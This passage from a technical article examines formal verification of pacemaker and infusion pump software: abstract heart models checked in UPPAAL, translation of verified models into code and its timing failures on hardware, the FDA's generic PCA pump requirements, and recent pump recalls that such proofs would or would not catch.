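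- H3 removes the AV node. A single path between atrium and ventricle now either conducts a signal or blocks it, unpredictably.
- H4 removes the path as well, which leaves the random heart.

H0 is only a starting point for the argument, because nobody could list all the regions of a heart, their connections and their settings, let alone check the result.

Each model in the chain is an over-approximation of the one before it, in a precise sense known as timed simulation. Model B simulates model A if it is possible to pair the states of A with states of B so that:

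- the starting states form a pair;
- whenever A can let some amount of time pass, B can let the same time pass, and they arrive at another pair;
- whenever A can take part in an event, such as an atrial beat, B can take part in the same event, and they again arrive at a pair.

B can then imitate every run of A step by step, so any property that holds for all runs of B also holds for all runs of A. The relation still holds when each heart model is combined with the same pacemaker. A single proof with H4 therefore covers H3, H2, H1 and H0, so engineers can check the model that needs less computation and apply the result to those that need more.

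In 2012 the group had checked one set of timer values, but with the chain, Jiang and colleagues checked their properties for all 8,000 combinations of the settings.

They conclude that the two rate properties also hold for "the real heart". That step is less secure than the rest of the chain. No automatic method exists for checking timed simulation between such models, so they checked it by hand, and they print the full proof only for the step from H2 to H3. The rule that merges tissue regions into paths requires a route without loops. In their 2011 paper, members of the same group wrote that extra pathways forming a loop are the most common cause of tachycardia. The rule doesn't cover such hearts, although the random heart still includes their beats because it allows any sequence of beats. No theorem about automata can establish that H0 includes every real heart, because that is a claim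 about physiology.

### Spurious and ambiguous counterexamples

Jiang and colleagues adapted counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a general method from computer science, to choose a heart model for each property. The engineer first checks the property on the most abstract model. If it holds, no further check is needed. If it fails, the engineer replays the counterexample on a more detailed model to see whether a heart could behave that way. If a heart could not, the engineer repeats the check with the more detailed model.

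For example, when checking mode switching, the group searched for a run in which racing atria lead to gaps of at most 400 milliseconds between ventricular beats. H3 produced one, but the pacemaker had no part in it, because every atrial beat travelled down the path to the ventricle. When they replayed the run on H2, the AV node had not yet recovered when the second beat arrived and blocked the signal, so the counterexample was spurious. They repeated the check on H2 and got a run with the fault they were looking for, in which the pacemaker delivered a pulse after each atrial beat it tracked.

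For endless-loop tachycardia, the follow-up began with the unrestricted random heart instead of the healthy version of 2012, and this time UPPAAL found the alternating pattern immediately. On H3, though, the same sequence of events had two explanations. The ventricular pulse might be sending a signal back to the atrium, which is the tachycardia, or the atrium might be beating fast by itself and the pacemaker following it, as it should when, for example, the wearer climbs stairs. Jiang and colleagues call such a counterexample ambiguous. They resolved the ambiguity by setting the atrium's own interval in H3 to at least 400 milliseconds, which left only the backward signal.

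The original method runs automatically and refines a model only when a counterexample is spurious. The ambiguous case is an addition for medical devices, where the same heart rate can be healthy or harmful depending on its cause. Jiang and colleagues did all the abstraction, replaying and refinement by hand, using their knowledge of physiology. If they had wrongly dismissed a counterexample as impossible, the method would not have caught the mistake.

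### Checking the models against real hearts

The nodes and paths of the chain come from the Virtual Heart Model, which the Penn group introduced in *Real-time Heart Model for Implantable Cardiac Device Validation and Verification* (Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, 2010) and used mainly for simulation. A simulated heart has to do one definite thing at each moment, so the Virtual Heart Model uses a formula where a model for proof allows a range.

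One formula gives the time for which the AV node blocks new signals after an early beat. If the beat arrives t milliseconds into the node's partial recovery, then in one set of values from the 2011 paper by Jiang and colleagues the blocking time is

T = 230 + 70 × (1 − (t/200)³)

The earlier a beat arrives, the longer the AV node blocks, which is how the node protects the ventricles when the atria beat too fast. A beat that arrives after 180 milliseconds makes the node block for about 249 milliseconds, and one that arrives after 100 milliseconds makes it block for about 291. In other heart tissue, earlier beats cause shorter blocking. Timed-automata tools like UPPAAL cannot directly handle a formula for this relationship, so the models used for proofs allow any blocking time between the minimum and the maximum.

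Much more detailed heart models already existed, but they did not suit this purpose. Jiang and Mangharam count more than ten parameters for each cell model and around 100,000 elements in a model of the whole heart. A pacemaker has two or three electrodes, and no patient's data could determine so many parameter values.

The group compared the Virtual Heart Model with a standard hospital test. A doctor threads a catheter into the atrium, paces the atrium slightly faster than its natural rate, and then adds one extra pulse. The doctor repeats this with the extra pulse earlier each time and measures how long the signal takes to get through the AV node. In one real patient, the delay began to grow when the extra pulse came less than 350 milliseconds after the last regular one. The node never blocked a signal, so the test could not show how long its blocking period was.

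The model produced similar curves. But the AV node's settings for blocking and partial recovery total at least 430 milliseconds in the simulation, compared with about 350 in the patient. The model therefore matched the pattern of the patient's response, but this does not confirm that its settings matched the patient's values. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements inside the heart provide only part of the information the model needs.

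The director of cardiac electrophysiology at the Philadelphia VA Hospital and electrophysiologists at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital also looked at the model's output for actual clinical cases. The group's website, mLAB, lists the conditions the model covers, including normal rhythm, slow rhythm, heart block, supraventricular tachycardia and tachycardia caused by the pacemaker, as well as faults such as a displaced lead. The model leaves out the heart's mechanical contraction, on the grounds that doctors can infer pumping from electrical timing.

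This is good evidence that the model can reproduce several important conditions, which is what a simulator needs. A proof requires evidence that no real heart behaves in a way the model excludes, and a specialist cannot confirm that by checking that a set of simulated rhythms looks right. The two rate properties were proved with the unrestricted random heart, which avoids this problem because it excludes nothing. The results about tachycardia depend on the model's limits on intervals and conduction delays being true of the patient.

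### Voltages and probabilities

Jiang and colleagues describe a heart model by Chen, Diciolla, Kwiatkowska and Mereacre (2013) that includes something timed automata leave out: the voltage of heart tissue as it rises and falls with each beat. The model is hybrid, meaning that some quantities change continuously according to equations while the system also jumps between states. Chen and colleagues combined it with a probabilistic model of the heart's natural pacemaker to get quantitative results instead of a yes or no.

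Jiang and colleagues criticize this extension of their work. They argue that a pacemaker responds only to the timing of beats, so the voltages add a great deal of complexity and little benefit. The complexity also forced the four researchers to use bounded model checking, which explores runs only up to a fixed length. This criticism seems right for the two rate properties, but less so for the probabilities. The random heart treats a bizarre sequence of beats and an everyday one as equally possible, so it cannot show how often a fault would occur or how quickly the battery would run down. Bernardeschi, Domenici and Masci (2017), in *A PVS-Simulink Integrated Environment for Model-Based Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, cite a study of pacemaker energy use that relied on PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. Using probabilities, however, requires somebody to supply realistic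 frequencies for each kind of patient.

Bernardeschi and colleagues object to repeatedly translating heart models. Engineers often build a realistic heart in Simulink, a widely used simulation program, and then write a simpler version for UPPAAL or PRISM. Doctors should check the simpler version too, but these tools are hard for them to use. Bernardeschi and colleagues therefore leave the heart in Simulink, write the pacemaker in the language of the theorem prover PVS, and run the two together. Doctors can watch the simulation, and engineers can prove properties of the same pacemaker model. However, the proofs don't include the detailed heart, which is used only in the simulation. The simulation can reveal a dangerous interaction only if someone has chosen a scenario that triggers it.

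## Keeping verified timing in the running code

The proofs in the previous section hold for models whose transitions take no time. In the simple timer from the first section, the pulse comes at exactly 1000 milliseconds. A real processor has to check the clock, run the instructions that decide what to do and switch on the output, and it may be busy with another task when the pulse is due. If this takes 0.3 milliseconds, the gap between beats is 1000.3 milliseconds, and the device violates a property that UPPAAL proved for the model.

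A delay this small would not affect a heart, and Boston Scientific's specification allows an error of 4 milliseconds either way on the main timing intervals. But nothing in the model keeps the delay that small. Its length depends on how the programmer organises the code. Singh, Wellings and Cavalcanti complain in *The Cardiac Pacemaker Case Study and its implementation in Safety-Critical Java* that earlier formal work on the pacemaker had mostly produced code fragments, with little thought about how to schedule them.

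Their own Java version checks the atrial lead at regular intervals, because the language had no timer that a program could set to go off once at a chosen moment. An atrial signal lasts 110 milliseconds in their figures, so a check every 55 milliseconds is enough to catch it. But the program uses the same check to detect an overdue beat, so a pulse could come 55 milliseconds late, far outside the tolerance. Their Ada version responds to timers directly, but its timing is harder to work out.

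### From UPPAAL to Stateflow

Pajic, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Safety-Critical Medical Device Development Using the UPP2SF Model*, took a verified model of the DDD pacemaker to a working circuit board. Their tool, UPP2SF, converts a UPPAAL model into a chart in Stateflow, the part of Simulink for designing state machines. Simulink can then generate C code from the chart. The group needed UPPAAL to verify the pacemaker against an unpredictable heart and Simulink to simulate a realistic one, because neither program can do both.

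A clock in UPPAAL can have fractional values, but a Stateflow chart of this kind advances in one-millisecond steps. Pajic and colleagues proved that these steps are enough for a large class of models. A model in this class cannot require a clock to be strictly greater than a number, so x ≥ 5 is allowed but x > 5 is not. If a run of such a model takes each transition as soon as possible, every transition happens at a whole number of milliseconds.

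To prove this, suppose the first transition at a fractional time comes 5.4 milliseconds after the previous one. All clocks showed whole numbers at that previous transition, because they start at zero and resets only set them to whole numbers. The limits are whole numbers too, so the clocks already satisfied at 5 milliseconds every lower limit they satisfy at 5.4. They also satisfied every upper limit, because their values were smaller then, and the differences between clocks never change as time passes. The transition was therefore possible at 5 milliseconds, and the run would have taken it then. The proof fails if conditions like x > 5 are allowed, because a clock that read zero at the previous transition satisfies this one at 5.4 milliseconds but not at 5.

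UPP2SF turns each automaton into a component of the chart. Stateflow runs the components in a fixed order, so a transition in one component may make a transition possible in another that has already run. UPP2SF therefore adds a component that runs last and restarts the chart if anything has changed, before the clock advances. The group's earlier, hand-designed Stateflow pacemaker had no such component. Its AV timer always ran before its upper rate timer, so the pulse came one step late when the upper rate interval ended, which caused several requirements to fail.

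### What the translation preserves

Pajic and colleagues show that the Stateflow chart follows one run of the UPPAAL model, in which every transition happens as soon as it can. Any safety property that UPPAAL has proved for all runs therefore holds in this one. But the documentation defines Stateflow's behaviour only informally, so they could not formally prove the translation correct. They wrote down how they believed such charts execute and reasoned from that.

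A single run is enough for the pacemaker, whose behaviour should be predictable, but not for the random heart, which is meant to vary. In the translated chart, every transition happens as early as it can, so the heart always beats as soon as its minimum wait is over. Simulating the chart therefore tests the pacemaker against only one heart behaviour.

The device needs code for the pacemaker alone, so the heart model must be removed from the chart. UPP2SF can do this automatically if the heart and pacemaker models communicate only by broadcasting events. It deletes the heart model, turns heartbeats into inputs and turns pacing pulses into outputs. However, the argument about runs applies to the complete chart, which has no inputs or outputs. Pajic and colleagues therefore tested the separated pacemaker model with signals at the edges of each timing interval and just beyond them. The model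 met every requirement in simulation, where the code is still modeled as taking no time to run.

### Seven failures on the board

The group ran the generated C code on a small Texas Instruments microcontroller under nano-RK, a real-time operating system designed to start tasks on time. A signal generator took the place of the heart. The pacemaker procedure ran once every millisecond and took 92 microseconds on average with the processor at 8 MHz, leaving more than 90% of the processor's time for other tasks.

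The procedure runs in one-millisecond steps, and a heartbeat can arrive at any point within a step. When one arrives, the processor sets a flag, and the procedure handles the beat at the next step. If it handled the beat immediately, a timer could run ahead. A beat halfway through a step would reset the timer to 0, and the next step would advance it to 1 after only half a millisecond. Pajic and colleagues added the wait of up to a millisecond to the input delay in the UPPAAL model and verified the safety properties again. The proof therefore covers this delay, but not the time the code takes to run.

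Each step also has to finish before the next one starts, and the chart may restart several times within a step. To find the worst case, the group added a counter to the UPPAAL model and proved that the chart runs at most six times per step. When they added the order in which the code handles inputs to the model, the limit fell to five. They inferred from their timing measurements that the chart never ran more than four times per step on the board.

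The proof limits the number of runs, but the length of each run still has to be measured. At 4 MHz, the longest measured step took 738 microseconds. If that step contained four runs, a fifth run of average length would bring it to about 923 microseconds, leaving little margin.

Pajic and colleagues then tested the board against 13 timing requirements. It failed seven with no tolerance and passed all 13 with the 4-millisecond tolerance. Even with no tolerance, it passed the five requirements that only forbid an event from happening too early, as expected, because a delay can only make an event later. The failures involved events that had to happen at an exact moment and signals that arrived near the edge of an interval. For example, the pacemaker should immediately register a ventricular signal that comes just after the refractory period. On the board this could take up to 1.232 milliseconds,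 with up to 1 millisecond spent waiting for the next step and 0.232 milliseconds on processing.

In hardware tests with one set of timer values, the requirements held in a relaxed form. This result is weaker than Jiang and Mangharam's claim that the method "ensures the closed-loop safety properties are retained" from the model to the code.

### Measuring the delay and correcting the timer

In *Assurance Cases in Model-Driven Development of the Pacemaker Software*, Jee, Lee and Sokolsky (2010) made measured delays part of the design process. They modelled the VVI mode as an automaton with two locations, one for the refractory period and one for the wait that follows. After a natural beat, the pacemaker waits longer than usual to give the heart a chance to keep its own rhythm. They used UPPAAL to confirm that the model kept to its timing limits no matter when the heart beat.

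Jee and colleagues generated C code for the reference hardware of the pacemaker challenge, ran it in a software simulator of the chip and measured how late events occurred. They adjusted the guards in the code by the measured delay, made the same change in the model and checked all the properties again. If any property had failed, they would have revised the model and code and repeated the process.

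Suppose the pulse must come no later than 1000 milliseconds after the last beat, and the measured delay is 1 to 3 milliseconds. A timer set to 1000 would produce the pulse between 1001 and 1003, which is too late, so the engineer sets it to 997, which produces the pulse between 998 and 1000. The engineer then changes the guard in the model to t ≥ 997 and runs UPPAAL again, because an earlier pulse may break another rule. The same correction to the upper rate timer would be a mistake, since a pulse that must not come before 400 milliseconds could then come at 398.

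The correction works only if the tests measured the longest delay. Jee and colleagues tested sequences of two events, chosen to cover every order of sensing and pacing that fell differently within the timing intervals. If some longer sequence caused a delay of 5 milliseconds, the pulse in the example would come at 1002 milliseconds, and the method would not reveal it. For devices that need more assurance, they suggest replacing the tests with worst-case execution time analysis, which calculates a limit from the program and the processor's design.

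They also set out an assurance case, a structured argument that gives the evidence for each safety claim, which a manufacturer could submit to a regulator. Their main claim is that the software is acceptably safe in VVI mode. Three claims support it:

- the model has the desired properties, with the UPPAAL results as evidence;
- the code generator translates the model correctly;
- the resulting code has the same properties within the timing tolerance, with test results as evidence for the timing.

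The argument assumes that the hardware is reliable and that the designer found all the important safety properties in Boston Scientific's document. It leaves out hazard analysis.

The claim about the code generator is the least secure. Jee and colleagues adapted the method of a tool, TIMES, and changed the generated code by hand to suit the chip. Their evidence is a published argument that TIMES is correct, a review of the changes and some tests. Pajic and colleagues, who include Lee and Sokolsky, later warned that code from TIMES does not always follow UPPAAL's rules. For instance, an engineer using UPPAAL can mark a location that the automaton must leave before anything else happens, but TIMES does not guarantee that the code will follow this rule. The small VVI model does not seem to use such locations, but the DDD model does. The assurance case lets a reviewer see which claim this problem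 affects and ask for better evidence for it.

### One program for several pumps

A correction that suits one device may be wrong for another. Kim (2015), in *Safety-Assured Model-Based Development of Real-Time Embedded Software for the Gpca Infusion Pump*, looked for a way to run the same PCA pump software, based on the FDA's generic requirements, on several makers' pumps. Kim first verified a UPPAAL model that ignores the hardware, then combined it with a model of each pump's software tasks, sensors and actuators and checked the timing again. If the check fails, the method changes the timing values in the shared code to compensate for that pump's delays. Kim chose the new values with integer linear programming, which finds whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints.

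Suppose a pump must start a dose between 100 and 200 milliseconds after the patient presses the button. If pump A's hardware adds 10 to 30 milliseconds, its code must take between 90 and 170 milliseconds. If pump B's hardware adds 40 to 90, its code must take between 60 and 110. Both pumps can meet the same requirement with different settings.

No timer setting would work for a pump whose hardware adds a delay of anywhere from 40 to 160 milliseconds, because the delay varies by 120 milliseconds and the requirement allows a range of only 100. Changing a timer can compensate for a long, steady delay, but it cannot reduce how much a delay varies.

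### Calculating the response time

Response-time analysis calculates the longest possible time between an input and the device's response. It combines the worst-case execution time of each piece of code with the model's description of which pieces run and in what order. The calculation is easiest on processors designed to execute every instruction in a predictable time.

Running an implant's processor more slowly saves battery power, and the same analysis can find the lowest speed that still meets every deadline. In measurements by Pajic and colleagues, the longest step took 738 microseconds at 4 MHz, and halving the processor speed doubled the time. At that rate, roughly 3 MHz would be enough to finish within a millisecond, or about 3.7 MHz allowing for the fifth run that their proof could not exclude.

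Abdellatif, Combaz and Sifakis build on an older idea that makes timing more predictable by giving each action a fixed duration. The program reads an action's input and releases its output exactly at the start and end of that duration, even if the calculation finishes early. The timing goes wrong only if an action takes longer than its allotted time. Their tools check for such overruns by combining a timed-automaton model of the software with a model of execution times on the platform.

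There is also a theorem that says how much delay a model must tolerate before a simple program can implement it. Suppose the program repeatedly reads its inputs, decides what to do and updates its outputs. Let L be the longest time one round takes and P the smallest interval its clock can measure. If the model still satisfies its properties when every reaction may be late by up to Δ, the program will satisfy them too, provided that

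Δ > 3L + 4P

With rounds of 1 millisecond and a clock that counts whole milliseconds, the model would have to tolerate delays of more than 7 milliseconds, but the pacemaker specification allows an error of only 4 milliseconds. A clock that counts tenths of a millisecond would reduce the required tolerance to 3.4 milliseconds. A program that fails this condition may still be correct, but the engineer then needs other evidence that it is.

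### Links that rest on trust

The two pacemaker projects relied on different evidence at each stage:

| Link | Pajic and colleagues | Jee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the required timing | Proved in UPPAAL | Proved in UPPAAL |
| The code follows the model | Argument by hand as far as Stateflow, then trust in Simulink's generator, plus tests | Published argument for TIMES, code review and tests |
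| The compiler translates the C code correctly | Trusted, apart from tests of the compiled program | Trusted, apart from tests of the compiled program |
| The hardware runs the program on time | Tested on a board | Measured in a simulator, with the hardware assumed reliable |

Verified compilation could strengthen the third link. CompCert, a C compiler developed at the French research institute Inria, has a computer-checked proof that the compiled program does what the C program specifies. But CompCert does not produce code for either of the chips in these projects, and its proof does not cover how long the program takes to run. Simulink's code generator would also remain unverified. Some model checkers can examine the C code directly, which reduces the need to trust the generator, but an engineer still has to specify how long each piece of code takes to run.

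Testing the finished device covers all these links at once, but only for the cases tested. Srivathsan's lecture slides, *Automata for Real-time Systems*, reproduce the opening of a 2013 paper by Jiang, Radhakrishnan and colleagues about a test bench for this purpose, the heart-on-a-chip. The group automatically converted their Virtual Heart Model into a design for a programmable chip. A circuit between the chip and the pacemaker reduces the signals to suitable strengths and keeps the two electrically isolated. The simulated heart responds to each pulse, so the bench tests the pacemaker and heart as a closed loop.

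Jiang, Radhakrishnan and colleagues connected the bench to a commercial Boston Scientific pacemaker and used endless-loop tachycardia as their case study. Testers can use the bench without access to the manufacturer's code, and it can expose scheduling delays and electrical interference that a timed automaton omits, but it can only reveal faults that the simulated heart triggers.

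## The FDA's generic infusion pump models

Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, including serious injuries and deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. *Toward the model-based development of a GPCA reference implementation* (Lee, 2011) takes these figures from an FDA white paper and lists software defects, user-interface problems and mechanical or electrical failures as the most common problems. The recalls are stronger evidence of faulty pumps than the reports, because an adverse event report does not prove that the pump caused the harm.

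FDA reviewers had little chance of finding a software defect before a pump went on sale. Most pumps reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer argues that a new device is at least as safe and effective as one already sold. *Verification of interactive software for medical devices* (Masci, Curzon and colleagues, 2013) reports that over 5,000 devices a year need this clearance and that a typical submission fills tens of thousands of printed pages. The reviewers have 90 days and work only from the documents, without examining the device.

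### One model to test many pumps

Arney, Jetley and colleagues at the FDA and the University of Pennsylvania objected, in *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model* (2007), that existing standards covered how a company developed its software and paid little attention to the software itself. To provide a different kind of evidence, they wanted to build a reference model, a formal model of a typical pump with the minimum safe behaviour that every pump of its type must have.

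Engineers would first use model checking to prove that the reference model has the required safety properties. They would then generate tests by stepping through the model and recording the inputs and expected outputs along each path. A reviewer could run these tests on every manufacturer's pump without seeing its code. Engineers would need to verify the model only once for the whole family of pumps, but the tests would provide weaker evidence about a pump than the proof provides about the model.

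Many of the techniques came from work on the Computer-Assisted Resuscitation Algorithm (CARA), US Army software that adjusted an infusion pump to maintain an injured patient's blood pressure. One group, which included Arney and Lee, had modelled CARA as state machines with variables. Ray and Cleaveland had verified small units of it and combined them step by step. CARA was a closed-loop system, whereas an ordinary PCA pump receives no information about the patient except button presses.

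The Generic Infusion Pump project began with hazards. Arney and colleagues listed those common to all infusion pumps, then those of small pumps, then those specific to PCA pumps. They drew on patents, safety standards, publications about pumps on the market and conversations with hospital staff. They then wrote requirements to deal with the hazards. For example, an air bubble in the line can kill, so a pump that detects one must stop before the bubble reaches the patient:

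T_stop < V / (S + eS)

Here T_stop is the time the pump takes to stop, V is the volume of the tubing, S is the pump's maximum speed and e is its speed tolerance. With 0.5 millilitres of tubing, a maximum speed of 100 millilitres an hour and a tolerance of 10%, the pump has about 16 seconds to stop.

To prevent overdoses, the pump may deliver a bolus (an extra dose on request) only if the total stays within a programmed maximum and enough time has passed since the last bolus. The requirements also do not allow any settings to be changed once the pump is running. However, the published state machine for the user interface appears to accept new settings even during a bolus, and checking the safety properties printed in the paper would not reveal this.

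### The GPCA package

The project's first full product was the Generic PCA (GPCA) package, which has three parts. The first is a hazard analysis, which lists the causes of each hazard, what the pump should do and what reduces the risk. One entry in Lee's slides is an overinfusion caused by too many bolus requests. The pump should sound an alarm and log the event, and flow sensors are the safeguard. The second part is a set of 97 safety requirements in English. Many use symbols such as "t minutes" instead of numbers so that they can apply to different pumps.

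The third part is a Simulink and Stateflow model made of two state machines. The Alarm Detecting Component monitors the sensors. The State Controller takes the pump through four stages: a power-on self-test, a drug check, dose programming, and infusion. During programming, the pump compares the dose with a drug library, a stored list of limits for each drug. The State Controller has more than 50 states and 100 transitions.

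In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (2011), Kim, Ayoub and colleagues rebuilt the State Controller by hand as timed automata in UPPAAL and left out the Alarm Detecting Component. They verified the automata and generated C code with TIMES, the tool Jee and colleagues had adapted for their pacemaker. They then ran the code on a used commercial pump.

### From an English sentence to a formula

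One GPCA requirement reads, "The pump shall issue an alert if paused for more than t minutes." The Stateflow model had transitions for time-outs but no times, so Kim and colleagues added a clock, x1, and chose a value for t, which they called MAX-PAUSED-T. They then wrote the requirement as

(InfusionPaused and x1 > MAX-PAUSED-T) → Alarm-TooLongInfusionPause

In UPPAAL, this arrow means "leads to". Whenever the condition on the left holds, the pump must eventually reach the alarm state on the right in every possible run. UPPAAL confirmed that the pump meets this requirement.

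The formula is weaker than the sentence because "eventually" sets no deadline for the alarm. If an invariant forces the automaton out of the paused state at exactly t minutes, the formula also holds whatever the pump does next, because the clock never exceeds the limit in that state. The team got some independent support from a hardware test, in which they paused the pump, waited longer than t minutes and saw it enter the alarm state.

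Other translations lost more of the original meaning. One requirement forbids normal bolus doses while the pump is sounding an alarm. The published formula rules out a bolus request only during the unknown-drug alarm, which is part of the stage before infusion. Another requirement limits the self-test to t seconds. The model does not include the steps of the test, so Kim and colleagues proved instead that an overlong self-test leads to an alarm.

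### Why 77 requirements stayed out

Kim and colleagues sorted all 97 requirements by whether they could formalise and verify them:

| Result | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formalised and verified in the model | 20 | An alert follows a pause that is too long |
| Possible to formalise, but the model lacks the detail | 23 | After a fault, the pump stops without finishing the current stroke |
| Not possible to formalise, but engineers can check the finished pump | 31 | The flow rate of a bolus is programmable |
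| Too vague, or about the pump's surroundings | 23 | Interruptions at low flow rates are "minimal" |

All 20 properties held, but the team had to change the model first. For instance, the pump is required to repeat alerts while it waits for input, but the model had no such alerts for some inputs. Kim and colleagues do not count this as an error in the GPCA model, because a separate user interface might have been meant to give the alerts. Nobody had recorded which part of the pump was responsible for which requirement.

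A more detailed model could cover another 23 requirements, for a total of 43, or 44%. The rest need better wording or a different kind of check. Which requirements can be formalised also depends on the method. Kim and colleagues judged that "programmable" cannot be formalised, but Masci, Curzon and colleagues wrote a similar requirement as a logical condition that each manufacturer must define for its own pump. A proof can then include the requirement, but someone still has to judge whether the manufacturer's definition is fair.

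### Contracts between components

*From Requirements to Code* (Murugesan, Heimdahl and colleagues, 2014) describes a more detailed model of the GPCA pump, built at the University of Minnesota with collaborators from Pennsylvania. The model was too large to verify in one piece, so the team gave each component a contract, which states what the component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees in return.

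Suppose an alarm component guarantees a stop signal whenever the reservoir is empty, and a motor component guarantees no flow while it receives that signal. Together the two contracts imply that the pump never runs on an empty reservoir. AGREE proves that the component contracts imply the requirements for the whole pump, and Simulink Design Verifier proves that the detailed model of each component satisfies its contract. The team translated the contracts from one tool to the other by hand, so a translation error could mean that the two tools checked different contracts.

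The modelling exposed ambiguities in the requirements before anyone proved anything. One requirement called for an alarm if the flow exceeded the prescribed rate by X% for more than Y minutes, without specifying whether the minutes had to be consecutive. With X at 20 and Y at 5, an alarm based on consecutive minutes would never sound for a pump that repeatedly ran at twice the prescribed rate for four minutes and then at the prescribed rate for one. The patient would get 80% too much drug. Murugesan and colleagues added a limit on the cumulative minutes and another on the volume delivered in any period of a given length.

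They generated C code from the verified model and ran it on a modified Baxter pump. Occasionally the software reported that the reservoir had been refilled when it hadn't. It stored the remaining volume as an 8-bit number, which can only hold values from 0 to 255, so subtracting from a volume of zero made the value jump to the top of the range.

The proofs had not revealed this because the behaviour violated none of the safety requirements they covered. The verification tool could have checked for such overflows, but the team had not used that option. The GPCA requirement for an empty-reservoir alarm has the same weakness. It refers to the calculated volume, so a pump that miscalculates the volume can still comply.

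### Proofs about buttons and displays

Masci, Curzon and colleagues found that almost half of the 97 requirements concern the user interface. They tested several on a commercial PCA pump without access to its code. They modelled the interface by systematically exploring how a similar pump responded to its buttons, then compared the model with the requirements using the theorem prover PVS.

One requirement calls for confirmation of "clearing of the pump settings and resetting of the pump". This could apply to either action alone or only to both in sequence, and the FDA confirmed that it applies to either alone. The first attempt at an automatic proof failed because the model allowed impossible states, such as a pump that infuses while switched off. After the team excluded these states, the proof succeeded.

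The result depends on what counts as confirmation. On this pump, the user resets the settings by holding down the power button for three seconds while a countdown runs, and the team treated the countdown screen as a request for confirmation. A regulator could reasonably disagree, but the method at least lets reviewers see this decision.

Masci, Ayoub and colleagues (2013), in *Model-Based Development of the Generic PCA Infusion Pump User Interface Prototype*, designed a new interface for the GPCA pump. The user changes a number with up and down buttons and moves a cursor with left and right buttons. They proved by induction that the displayed value and the volume to be infused always stay between 0 and 99,999. The values start within this range, and no button press takes them out of it. PVS can complete the proof in under a second.

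The FDA's list omitted some of the most useful rules for number entry. In earlier studies of commercial pumps, members of this group had found design problems in number entry and verified fixes for them. They recommend that a pump block any key press that would produce an invalid number, such as a second decimal point, and tell the user. A pump that ignores such a key press without warning could turn 100.1 into 1001. They also recommend displaying 0.5 instead of .5, and 1 instead of 1.0, which a nurse could misread as 10. The prototype follows these display rules, but the team checked this by looking at the screen because the proof did not cover the code that draws the numbers.

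### Requirements for other pumps

Brian Larson and John Hatcliff at Kansas State University worked with a colleague on a fuller set of requirements for an open-source PCA pump. Their document, published in 2013, is more than 60 pages long and follows a US aviation handbook on requirements. It describes the pump's architecture, safety and security, and how nurses and patients use it. It therefore includes much of the context that Kim and colleagues had found missing from the GPCA model.

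The FDA's own researchers also worked on insulin pumps. The agency lists a 2010 hazard analysis for a generic insulin pump and a 2011 set of safety requirements. According to Masci, Ayoub and colleagues, Xu and Maibaum later modelled the pump's controller in Event-B and verified selected timing requirements. These requirements were for a pump that delivers programmed doses, and meeting them does not show that an algorithm has chosen the right dose for the wearer.

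### What holds without a patient model

Kim and colleagues connected their pump model to an environment that can press any button or report any hardware fault at any moment. Like the unrestricted random heart, this environment is an over-approximation, so the 20 properties hold for the model however nurses, patients or visitors behave. Verification needs no patient measurements because the properties concern only what the pump does.

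For the same reason, the proofs cannot show that a permitted dose is safe. Suppose a limit of 10 millilitres is right for a solution of 1 milligram per millilitre. If a nurse loads a solution of 5 milligrams per millilitre instead, the patient can receive 50 milligrams rather than 10. The pump's drug check may catch the mistake, but in the GPCA model the result of the check depends on the user's answers.

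The 2007 reference model included a simple patient, who pressed the button whenever the drug level fell below a pain threshold. Arney and colleagues assumed that this patient used up the drug faster than the pump's background rate supplied it, so the level always fell between boluses. That assumption excludes the patient from the first section who eliminated the drug slowly and whose drug level rose past the danger line on a steady infusion. The model was adequate for generating button presses, but it could not show an overdose from the background rate alone.

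### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Such proofs might catch some of the faults that lead to recalls. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* of February 2026 concerns Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix pump. Its interface froze if a nurse entered a rate that had two leading zeros, such as 0010, and exceeded the drug library's limit, then pressed "Back" or "OK". Reprogramming the pump could thus interrupt an infusion already under way. According to EIN Presswire's copy of the notice, the manufacturer had reported two serious injuries and no deaths, but these figures also cover a separate battery fault.

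The GPCA requirements cover this situation by requiring the pump to sound an alarm and prompt the user to revise any programmed value that exceeds a limit. Kim and colleagues' UPPAAL model includes such a check but does not represent the individual digits a nurse types. The PVS interface would not have shown the fault either, because it stores the displayed value as a number, which makes 0010 and 10 identical. Finding the fault would probably have required analyzing the code that reads the keys or testing the pump with unusual number formats.

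An earlier Ivenix defect shows how a formal property can omit part of the requirement it represents. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Ivenix Infusion System (IIS), LVP Software* (2024) describes an unrecoverable false alarm that could occur when a nurse loaded a tubing set with a blockage upstream of the pump. Arney and colleagues had required that a blockage alarm clear once the pressure falls and the user resets it. But the property they printed for a blockage requires only that the alarm be active and the pump stopped, which a pump permanently stuck in the alarm would satisfy.

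The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* explains that software in the Tandem Mobi insulin pump could falsely detect a motor failure. That motor only makes the pump vibrate to alert the wearer, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0427-2026*, a copy of the recall record. The false detection still stopped insulin delivery. MedTech Dive reports four serious injuries by 4 November 2025.

A requirement to stop after a detected failure would not have helped, since the pump did stop. Stopping is usually the safer response for an opioid pump, because the patient is left in pain but keeps breathing. But without insulin, a diabetic's blood sugar rises to a dangerous level. The requirements for an insulin pump therefore also have to limit false alarms, and deciding how long an interruption is tolerable takes knowledge of the patient.

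Another Tandem fault affected the dosing itself. In a 2025 recall record, the FDA describes software that misjudged the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data if the reading at either end of the gap was above 255 milligrams per decilitre. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. Engineers could specify the correct calculation without a patient model, but they would need one to work out how much harm an error could do.

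Some faults lie outside the software. Fresenius also recalled tubing sets for its large-volume pumps because some had been improperly assembled, MedTech Dive reports. A verified controller might detect a resulting leak or blockage through its sensors, but a proof about the software cannot establish that the tubing was assembled correctly.

### No documented use by manufacturers

The FDA intended manufacturers to adapt the generic models and use them to check their own pumps. Its project page names academic collaborators and invites device developers to take part, but names no company that used the models and no device review that relied on them. The University of Pennsylvania's project site still describes use by manufacturers and in regulatory review as the "ultimate goal".

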